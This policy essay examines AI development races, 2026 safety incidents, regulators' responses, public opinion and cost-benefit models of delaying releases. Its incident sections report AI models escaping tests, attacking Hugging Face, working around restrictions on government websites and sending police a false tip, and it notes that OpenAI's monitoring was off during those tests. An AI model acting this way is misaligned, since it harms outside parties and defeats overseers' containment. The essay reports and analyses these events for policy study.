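The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) links the breach to haste. Months before the breach, two employees wrote to executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say OpenAI then added no security measures. Marcus (2026) reproduces their account in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

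The two employees had warned about a weakness that OpenAI later identified, and the newspaper saw their emails. A tight schedule therefore probably contributed to the breach. But the model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, so a launch deadline for it can't explain the hurry.

A tight schedule is also not proof of competition. However, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) reports that Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, thought OpenAI's security was what one would expect from a laboratory that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors than about strengthening its infrastructure. This is an outside expert's judgement, not evidence of what the executives were thinking. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company takes all safety concerns seriously but needs to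 improve faster.

Former OpenAI employees have since added to the criticism. One who resigned from safety work blamed a fast-paced culture for raising the risk of failures, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), three others say OpenAI fired them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. If the three are right, other employees have less reason to report a rushed test. The dispute offers little evidence about whether competition from rivals caused the rush.

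### OpenAI's pause

After the breach, OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it improved its security and looked for stronger evidence that the models would behave as intended. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports "great cost and delays" to the company's research. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Experts estimated that the investigation used another $4 million to $15 million worth of computing power, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

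OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the breach, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework, which requires safeguards during development as well as before release. This could be the first time a frontier developer has committed to slowing work on its own model because of the model's cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

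OpenAI paused while its main rival, Anthropic, kept going, which no company would do in a simple race to the bottom. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, when a delay could be especially costly.

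However, OpenAI may have had little choice. The breach had already embarrassed it, and members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) reported in July, more than three weeks before OpenAI announced the pause, that some experts thought the company's own framework already required one, because the models that attacked Hugging Face might already have reached the "Critical" level.

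The pause was also short and partial. OpenAI kept working on customer products and restarted the large training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. By late October, GPT-6 Astra was only one point behind Anthropic's best model on Artificial Analysis' index. A delay of several weeks didn't push OpenAI out of the race, though a longer one might have.

### Incidents at other developers

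Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests or attacked outside systems. Some of these incidents have explanations other than the race. In Meta's case, the new risk came from outside testing, which is supposed to make models safer. An independent testing company had set up the test wrongly, which let the model reach the internet and hack another organisation's system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

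In October 2026, Anthropic reported another set of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies, during tests and everyday work inside the company. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

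Anthropic described the impact as minimal but stopped giving models live internet access in any of its internal evaluations. Its report is evidence of poor containment and slow detection, but it doesn't link the actions to a rushed release or a rival. The actions also took place inside the company, so a longer wait before public release wouldn't have prevented them.

### An experiment on racing and risk

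It is hard to tell from these cases what a developer would have done without rivals, because every developer in them has rivals. An experiment could in principle compare how people act with and without rivals. In July 2026 Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the study of volunteers who raced in pairs. The researchers recruited 471 people online and included 338 of them in their main analysis.

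Each player represented a company. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The winner received 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. An unsafe choice moved the player further ahead than a safe one and earned 1.4 more points in that round, whatever the rival did. A winning or tied player who suffered a setback lost everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by the group's cap of 10%, 60% or 90%.

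On average, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the cap was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The results supported neither of the researchers' advance predictions, one about the cap and the other about attitudes to risk. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the first two. That group chose the unsafe option significantly more often in a simple comparison, but the difference wasn't significant in the main analysis, which excluded the first round.

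The similar results at 60% and 90% don't mean players ignored the danger. This table shows what a player would earn on average in a nine-round race against a rival who always chose the safe option.

| Cap on the risk | Always safe | Unsafe once | Always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 109 points | 109 points |
| 60% | 59 points | 103 points | 49 points |
| 90% | 59 points | 99 points | 12 points |

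A single unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize, and it carried only a 10% risk of a setback even with a cap of 90%. Raising the cap from 60% to 90% therefore hardly changed the reward for making one unsafe choice. But if both players make one, they tie, and each must then make another to get ahead. This could lead two careful players into a dangerous race.

#### Copying a rival and falling behind

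In the researchers' exploratory analysis, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high when the rival had just made one. A player who would otherwise choose the unsafe option half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time. In the analysis they had planned in advance, which accounts for differences between pairs, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

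The weaker link between falling behind and unsafe choices appeared mainly after rounds in which both players had chosen safely. But among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to make another. People who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later, though this link weakened when the researchers accounted for the rest of the game.

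Fernández Domingos and Han also built a simulation with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting either safely or unsafely. When higher-earning strategies spread strongly, the always unsafe strategy did best with a cap of 10%, starting unsafely and then copying did best at 60%, and starting safely and then copying did best at 90%. OpenAI's clause on rivals resembles this last strategy, since OpenAI begins with strict requirements and may relax them if a competitor is careless. Two players who start safely and then copy each other stay safe until one makes an unsafe choice. The simulation matched the volunteers best when it included a lot of random behaviour, so it is only a rough guide to how they decided.

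#### From volunteers to companies

The experiment supports the idea that a race can lead people to make unsafe choices even if they aren't unusually reckless. Ordinary volunteers chose the unsafe option more than half the time, so careful managers at a company might also take risks if they think a rival is doing the same.

But the experiment can't show how often this happens in AI companies. A company has more at stake than £2, and its lawyers, safety staff and directors may disagree about a release. In the game, only the player who took the risk could suffer a setback, but a dangerous AI model can harm people who had no part in the decision. Volunteers might have been more careful if their choices could hurt strangers, or less careful if strangers bore most of the loss. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, funded part of Han's work.

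The main limitation is that every player had a rival. The researchers varied the danger of unsafe choices but not the amount of competition, so they couldn't measure how much competition adds to unsafe choices. That would require a comparison group that faced the same risks and rewards for speed but had no one to race against.

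## What do regulators fear from the race, and how does the public influence them?

Regulators can't observe what a developer would have done without rivals, so each tends to concentrate on the harm it has the legal power to act against. Competition authorities fear that a few companies will end up controlling AI. Consumer agencies fear that companies sell products before anyone knows their effects, especially on children. Security bodies fear that new models will help people carry out attacks, and financial supervisors fear a crash. Public alarm has most clearly influenced the consumer agencies.

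### Competition authorities fear too few rivals

The *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (2024) sets out the worries of the heads of four authorities: Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the European Commission's competition department, the US Justice Department's antitrust division and the FTC. They feared that a few companies could control the specialised chips, computing power, data and expert staff that every developer needs. They also feared that companies that already dominate digital markets could use their control of distribution to favour their own AI, for example by building an assistant into software that most offices use, and that large companies could use partnerships and investments to "undermine or coopt competitive threats".

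The statement built on the CMA's earlier work. In April 2024 the CMA had published six principles for the foundation model market, after finding more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few technology companies.

None of these competition concerns is about developers competing too hard. One principle in the joint statement could make caution harder to defend. The authorities want AI products from different companies to work together, and they promised to scrutinise "any claims that interoperability requires sacrifices to privacy and security". Their suspicion is reasonable, because a dominant company can use safety as an excuse to shut out a rival. But a developer that restricts access for real safety reasons, for example by initially giving only defenders a model that can find software flaws, might have to justify its decision to a competition authority.

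The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examines Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. According to public accounts, the three investments totaled $24.3 billion. The cloud companies received large stakes and a share of some revenue, and in some cases consultation or exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services.

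FTC staff thought developers without such a partner might find it harder to get computing power and engineers, while those with one might find it expensive to move to another cloud. The cloud companies also build their own models, and the partnerships gave them confidential information about their partners' technology, finances and customers that they could use to compete. When the FTC released the study, Lina Khan, then its chair, said such partnerships could "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". The staff didn't assess whether anyone had broken the law.

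The FTC's commissioners disagreed about the study. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) partly dissented and emphasised that AI could drive innovation, economic growth and productivity. He became the FTC's chairman days later.

Since then, the authorities have scrutinized companies' control of distribution more actively than the partnerships. In March 2025 the CMA decided that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but hadn't gained control of it. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Meta was unlawfully keeping rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp.

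On 16 October 2026, the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software (*Proposed decision*, 2026), which would let the authority impose specific rules of conduct on the company. *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the CMA cited barriers to switching and was examining how Microsoft bundles its products, as well as rivals to its AI assistant, Copilot. The public consultation has since closed.

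### Consumer agencies fear untested products

In September 2025 the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The companies were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, its parent company Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC was concerned that chatbots imitate human feelings and behave like a friend, which may lead children and teenagers to trust and form relationships with them.

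Some of the FTC's questions relate directly to early release. The agency asked how each company tests for harmful effects before releasing a chatbot, how it monitors those effects afterwards, and how it makes money from the time people spend with the product. A company that earns more when users keep talking has a reason to make its chatbot agreeable, even when a user needs to hear something else. For this reason, one participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* considered competition a major factor in suicides linked to chatbots.

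The FTC ran the inquiry as a study, which lets it demand answers without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Ferguson said it was important to consider how chatbots affect children, but he also wanted American companies to keep their lead in AI, so the agency asked about rushed products without wanting to slow the industry much.

A year later the FTC took a tougher approach. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). The day before, technology leaders had signed the White House accord on self-regulation (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

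Two weeks after that, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, and plans to make senior executives testify. The FTC probably asked for marketing materials because of the limits of consumer law. If a model attacks another company's computers during an internal test, that doesn't harm its developer's customers, but the developer may have deceived them if it advertised careful testing and didn't do it.

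On the day the FTC sent the demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. They allege that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

### Security bodies fear cyberattacks and biological weapons

Security bodies worry most about what criminals or hostile governments could do with a stronger model. When the US Commerce Department created the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, it told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre replaced the US AI Safety Institute, which had a broader remit. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few months earlier, with a similar change of emphasis.

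Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in May 2025 that AI would almost certainly make hacking more effective. Attackers already needed only days to exploit a software flaw after its disclosure, and the centre expected AI to shorten that time further. Organisations that are slow to fix their systems would then be exposed for longer.

The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, up from about a tenth of the time in early 2024. By August 2026, OpenAI thought its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

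The institute also found evidence against a simple race to the bottom. Its testers took about 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Developers can therefore strengthen particular safeguards while they race, although the testers eventually got past the safeguards of every system they examined.

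Some developers put less effort into safeguards than others. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. A security body therefore has to worry about the least careful developer as well as the leading ones, particularly when anyone can download that developer's model.

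The focus on misuse leaves out the harm a model can cause without a malicious user. No criminal told OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Safeguards against malicious requests do little to stop a model that attacks somebody while trying to complete a legitimate test.

### Rules take longer to write than models take to replace

A regulator usually has to gather evidence, publish a proposal, consult the companies and defend its decision in court. If a rule took two years to write and each leading model kept its position for four months, six models would have lost the lead by the time the rule was finished.

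The FTC's study of partnerships illustrates the delay. The FTC ordered the companies to provide information in January 2024, collected it until September and published the findings in January 2025. Three days later, DeepSeek released R1, which led investors to question how much computing power a developer needed. The sums in the study were soon out of date too. In April 2026, Amazon promised to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, more than all three partnerships in the study combined.

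The CMA had to change a remedy while still designing it. It wants Google to offer people a choice of search service on Android phones and in the Chrome browser, and in September the CMA (2026) expanded its proposals to include AI assistants as well as search engines. According to Telecompaper's *UK wants Google to add AI assistants to Android, Chrome search choice*, the authority said people increasingly use services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity in place of a search engine. A choice limited to search engines would have left out some of Google's most important new rivals.

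A regulator can avoid some of this delay by setting broad duties instead of describing particular products. A duty to test for serious harm before release would apply to any new model, whereas a list of required tests might be obsolete within a year. But a broad duty leaves companies and courts to argue over what it requires. It also gives more power to whoever understands the technology best, usually the developer.

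### Companies know more than regulators

Regulators need information that AI developers have, but they mostly know what the companies choose to publish. Economists call this an information asymmetry. A developer also knows what its unreleased models can do, how much testing each one received and which employees objected to a release.

The FTC began its partnerships study partly for this reason. Its staff found that press reports and company announcements "left gaps" in their understanding of deals worth billions of dollars, so the agency used its legal power to demand documents. The public learned less than the staff did, because the FTC had to combine or anonymise details to protect trade secrets.

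Legal demands also work only if officials know what to ask for. Philadelphia police didn't know for two months that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip, so they couldn't have asked about it. After Anthropic disclosed its models' misuse of government systems in October 2026, the White House's new AI task force announced that every AI company must report such incidents immediately and fix the cause. Curi notes that Ferguson co-chairs the task force.

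Immediate reporting would help officials catch up, but a company still has to notice an incident before it can report it. OpenAI's monitoring software wasn't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. A reporting rule may discourage a careless company from looking closely for incidents, unless the penalty for poor monitoring would hurt it at least as much as admitting a problem.

The delay and the lack of information make each other worse. Officials need time to get a company's documents and understand them, and by then the company may have replaced the model the documents describe. A regulator that skips this work can act sooner, but it has to rely more on what companies tell it.

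### What the public says about speed

Americans strongly prefer AI safety to speed when asked to choose between them. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organisation that promotes American competitiveness in technology, surveyed 3,128 US adults in April and May 2025. Eighty percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing those rules. Large majorities of both Democrats (88%) and Republicans (79%) chose to maintain the rules.

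The same survey found that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many people must hold both views. They may believe the country can lead while keeping its rules, or they may never have had to choose between the two. The survey covered the two goals in separate questions, so politicians can't learn from it what people would give up to stay ahead of China.

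Other polls have found similar views. In the Axios Harris Poll of May 2025, 77% of Americans wanted companies to take their time and get AI right, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults that autumn and found only 5% supported fast development without regulation. Sixty-four percent thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. The institute campaigns for a slowdown, so its choice of questions deserves more suspicion than Gallup's, but its results are similar.

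These surveys probably overstate how much delay people would accept. "Getting it right" sounds better than "moving fast", and respondents give up nothing by choosing it. None of the questions specified how long the delay would be or what people would lose, such as a year's use of a medical tool. But all the surveys came before the Hugging Face breach and the other incidents of 2026, which may have increased support for caution.

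People have taken up AI quickly. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to OpenAI. The Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that 34% of US adults had used it, about twice the share in 2023. Worry has grown too. In June 2025, Pew found that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

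This growth is weak evidence of what the public thinks about risk. Some people in the industry treat it as the public's real opinion, arguing that people show what they want by what they use. But a student who stops using a chatbot loses its help with homework and doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely. People can consistently use a product and want stricter rules for everyone who makes it, just as most drivers support speed limits.

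But developers see every day which models customers choose, while politicians hear the public's views on safety mainly through occasional polls and after something has gone wrong. Developers therefore get faster and more precise feedback from customers than politicians get from voters, and much of that customer feedback rewards speed.

### How alarm about children led to an inquiry

The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots followed four weeks of public alarm. On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the next day. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would answer for harm to children. Attorneys general are elected in most states, so they have a direct reason to respond to angry parents.

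A day later, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old boy in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. Adam's father, Matthew, later told a Senate hearing that ChatGPT had discouraged Adam from seeking help from his parents. The FTC sent its orders to the seven companies on 11 September, five days before that hearing.

This sequence doesn't prove that the alarm caused the inquiry, because FTC staff may have begun preparing it earlier. But Melissa Holyoak, one of the three commissioners who voted for the inquiry, cited reports of alarming conversations between chatbots and young users to explain her concern. She also cited reports that employees had warned companies they were releasing companion chatbots without doing enough to protect children. Public reporting therefore influenced at least one vote, and some of that reporting revealed the pressure to release chatbots.

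The cause of the FTC's 2026 investigation is harder to trace. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) connects the October subpoenas with mounting public concern, but the FTC had opened the investigation that summer, so Anthropic's October disclosures can't have prompted it. They may have made the agency act more forcefully.

Public alarm can also lead to bad rules. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns against a "moral panic". State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, and Ambrose objects that many of them copy measures that have worked poorly on social media, such as age checks and bans. Companies could face different rules in each state, and children could lose access to useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards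 and safeguards against documented harms.

Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies and often opposes regulation of them. The argument about copied rules is still persuasive, since a legislator under pressure to act within weeks will probably copy an existing law. But waiting for documented harm can mean waiting until a child has died, and it doesn't help prevent a catastrophe that has never happened before.

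People tend to be more alarmed by harms with identifiable victims. A grieving parent can testify before the Senate, but a biological attack prevented by better testing leaves no victims to speak about it. Public pressure may therefore make companies more careful with children's chatbots without giving them much reason to spend longer testing a frontier model for rarer and larger dangers.

### What 272 experts expect

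Experts are more worried about those larger dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the judgements of 272 specialists from 37 countries on 24 risks. They rated the risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, they saw the group's ratings and anonymous reasons and could revise their own.

Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The table shows the average probability they gave to a catastrophe for four risks.

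| Risk | If current practices continue | With pragmatic, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5 on average, tied for the highest of any risk. They thus took seriously both the race and the concentration of power that might follow it, the two sides of the competition authorities' problem. They expected ordinary measures to reduce the danger from the race more than the danger from concentration.

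The differences between the risks are less certain than the decimal places imply. Under current practices, the 95% interval runs from 12% to 22% for competitive dynamics and from 12% to 25% for concentration of power. The risks also overlap, since a race could lead to a cyberattack, so adding their percentages would be wrong. The survey left each expert to imagine what "pragmatic" measures would be.

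Only 68 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not in the top five. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities of extreme events than people with a good forecasting record. So the figures are better evidence of what worries AI specialists than of how likely a catastrophe is.

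The experts assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with these risks to general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations). But a race can weaken both, because it penalises careful developers and gives all developers a reason to lobby for looser rules. According to the study, the two groups could end up "weakening together" instead of making up for each other's failures.

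One expert rated governance bodies as "highly vulnerable" to competitive dynamics, citing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as an agency whose priorities can shift with the political climate. Another objected to calling such bodies vulnerable to failures of governance, because officials who fail to govern are responsible for the harm and usually don't suffer it. These views are compatible, since a race can put pressure on regulators while other people suffer the harm when they give way.

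A more optimistic participant thought developers could calm the race with only a little coordination, because none of them wants an accident that turns the public against the whole industry. They could form a mutual insurer, a company owned by its policyholders, which would set minimum safety standards and check that members met them. The insurer couldn't cover the worst catastrophes, but each developer would have a reason to make its rivals more careful, because it would share the cost of their smaller accidents.

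## How can a regulator weigh the risk of early release against the benefits of innovation?

If a regulator requires extra testing of a model that would help doctors detect cancer earlier, some patients may die because of the delay. That loss is hard to weigh against the risk of early release because the benefits of a new model are usually likely but modest for each person, while there is a small chance of enormous harm.

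### Precaution and permission by default

Policymakers usually start from one of two positions. As Communications of the ACM explains, a government that follows the precautionary principle limits or bans a technology in advance if it considers the risks too great. Under "permissionless innovation", companies can mostly go ahead, and the government intervenes after something goes wrong. In practice, the choice determines whether the developer has to show that a model is safe enough or the regulator has to show that it is too dangerous.

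Precaution makes most sense when wrongly delaying a release is easier to correct than wrongly allowing it. Holding back a safe model for three months costs the public three months of benefits, but letting a developer publish a dangerous model's weights is a permanent mistake. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile even if the model is probably safe, because tests may reveal a danger while the regulator can still stop the release.

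The best argument for permission by default is that nobody sees the products that regulation prevents. A patient injured by a faulty medical device can sue, but one who dies because no one developed a better device never knows that it was possible. Officials therefore hear much more about the products they should have stopped. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Adam Thierer, a prominent advocate of permissionless innovation, calls nuclear power the "ultimate example" of a technology that precaution has suppressed. Some countries burned more coal as a result, and the pollution killed people. But high construction costs and cheap gas also held nuclear power back.

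OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the only way to deal with AI's risks properly is to "ship product and learn" (quoted in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Thierer would accept some precaution if a harm were "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Many people who favour precaution would drop "highly probable". A 5% chance of a catastrophe isn't highly probable, but few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing.

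A regulator also doesn't have to take one position on all AI. Stout (2026) argues in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* that the harder question is where the risk arises and whether a rule targets that point. If a bank uses an ordinary model to reject loan applications unfairly, the rule should apply to the bank's decisions. If a model can find flaws in almost any software, the danger comes from the model itself, so a rule on its release targets the risk better.

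### A delay in numbers

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a new model would bring the public $2 billion of benefit a month but might cause $200 billion of harm. Three months of testing would cost $6 billion in delayed benefit and cut the chance of harm from 5% to 1%. That would reduce the expected harm by $8 billion, which is more than the testing would cost.

Three more months would cost another $6 billion but cut the chance of harm only from 1% to 0.5%, which reduces the expected harm by $1 billion. The regulator should therefore allow the release after three months, unless the harm would exceed $1,200 billion.

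| Size of the harm | Saved by the first three months | Saved by the next three months | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $4 billion | $0.5 billion | None |
| $200 billion | $8 billion | $1 billion | Three months |
| $1,000 billion | $40 billion | $5 billion | Three months |
| $2,000 billion | $80 billion | $10 billion | Six months |

According to *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025), US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they judge safety rules. At that value, $1.2 trillion corresponds to 120,000 deaths, and the roughly 1.3 million US deaths from Covid-19 correspond to about $13 trillion.

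Suppose two officials agree about the model's benefits and about how much the tests would help. One thinks the worst realistic outcome is a very expensive cyberattack, and the other thinks it is a pandemic that someone created with the model's help. The first would release the model after three months. The second would keep testing, because another three months would save $65 billion on average. They disagree about whether the harm could exceed $1,200 billion, though they may seem to disagree about how much innovation matters.

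The monthly benefit should include only the improvement over models that people can already use. If a rival sells something almost as good, the public might lose only $0.3 billion a month, and the second three months of testing would be worthwhile even with a harm of $200 billion. In a close race, a delay can cost a company many sales while costing the public very little, so a company's estimate of its own losses is a poor guide to what society loses.

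### Why cost-benefit analysis strains

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works well for road safety because accidents happen often enough for officials to count. They can't count AI catastrophes in the same way. If each release had a 1% chance of causing one, 100 releases would still have a 37% chance of passing without any. At 0.5% per release, the chance would be 61%. A hundred safe releases would therefore barely help a regulator tell whether the risk was 1% or 0.5%, which is the reduction the second three months of testing were meant to achieve.

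The average harm also depends heavily on the worst cases. If nine out of ten harmful releases cost $200 billion and one in ten cost $12,000 billion, the average would be $1,380 billion, enough to justify the longer delay. An official who looked only at the typical accident would get the wrong answer, but there may be no evidence about the worst accidents.

If the possible harm is large enough, a cost-benefit calculation can justify almost any delay. At $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would count as $80 quadrillion. A three-month delay costing $6 billion would then be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by one in 13 million. No test can measure such a small change. A regulator can still calculate how much a delay would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost, then ask testers whether they could plausibly achieve that reduction.

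Cost-benefit analysis can favour caution despite these difficulties. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that it already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without giving special weight to people in the distant future. Jones reaches a similar conclusion about AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

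Jones estimates how much society should spend each year to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction within ten years, and unlimited spending could halve that risk. The optimal amount is 15.8% of GDP, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. Most of the scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP, but some justify spending nothing, mainly those that combine a low risk with ineffective safety work. No one knows how much risk a billion dollars of safety work would remove. Jones studies spending rather than delay, so the results don't show how long a regulator should delay a release.

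### How much risk is growth worth?

An earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which became a journal article in 2024, asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% for every year that people use it, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People should continue as long as

*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*.

Here *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the growth rate, and *v* is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. For an average American, *v* is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000. At first, the expected loss from a year of AI is 1% × 6 = 6%, which is less than the 10% growth it brings, so the risk is worth taking. But as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so *v* rises.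 They should stop when *v* reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the growth.

How long people should use AI depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. If doubling consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, they should use AI for 40 years. They would then be 55 times richer if they survived, but the total risk of extinction would be 33%. If doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

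The answer is just as sensitive to the size of the risk. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the first year of AI brings a 12% loss and only a 10% gain, so people shouldn't use it at all. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up". Experts can't reliably tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk, yet the difference can change the best choice from 40 years of AI to none.

In a second version of the model, people face the extinction risk only once, when they adopt AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking, depending on what AI would bring.

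| Fall in the value of an extra dollar when consumption doubles | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About half | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Three quarters | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Seven eighths | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited consumption justifies little more risk than 10% growth does, because people who are already rich gain little from more money. Halving the death rate matters far more, because a longer life doesn't lose its value the way extra consumption does, and people can weigh it directly against the risk of dying.

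A regulator could therefore reasonably accept more risk for a model that would save lives than for one that would mainly raise incomes. But a developer shouldn't be able to justify a risky chatbot by pointing to cures that some other system might discover. Jones also notes that poorer people would accept more risk than richer ones for the same growth, so officials in a rich country may be more cautious than people in poorer countries would want.

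The model's main limitation is that people can only use AI or not use it. They can't wait for a safer version, although Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work can still reduce the risk.

### Does waiting teach anything?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes a formal case for waiting. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it by then won't be able to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so sectors should adopt gradually, starting with those that could do the least damage.

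A sector should switch when its gain this year is greater than

*μ* × *λ* × *η* × the loss from being stuck.

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes if it is, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, these start at 20%, 5% and 50%, so the chance of a disaster that leaves the sector unable to switch back is 0.5% a year. Even in the least dangerous sector, that outcome would cost 50 times a year's output. The new technology would therefore have to be 25% more productive than the old one to justify adopting it at the start. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* falls to about 8%, and a much smaller advantage is enough.

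A technology that improves faster should take longer to spread through the whole economy. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. This is because a more capable technology does more damage if people misuse it, and a few years' delay loses relatively little when most of the benefits lie in the future. By the formula above, though, the least dangerous sectors should adopt the faster-improving technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18.

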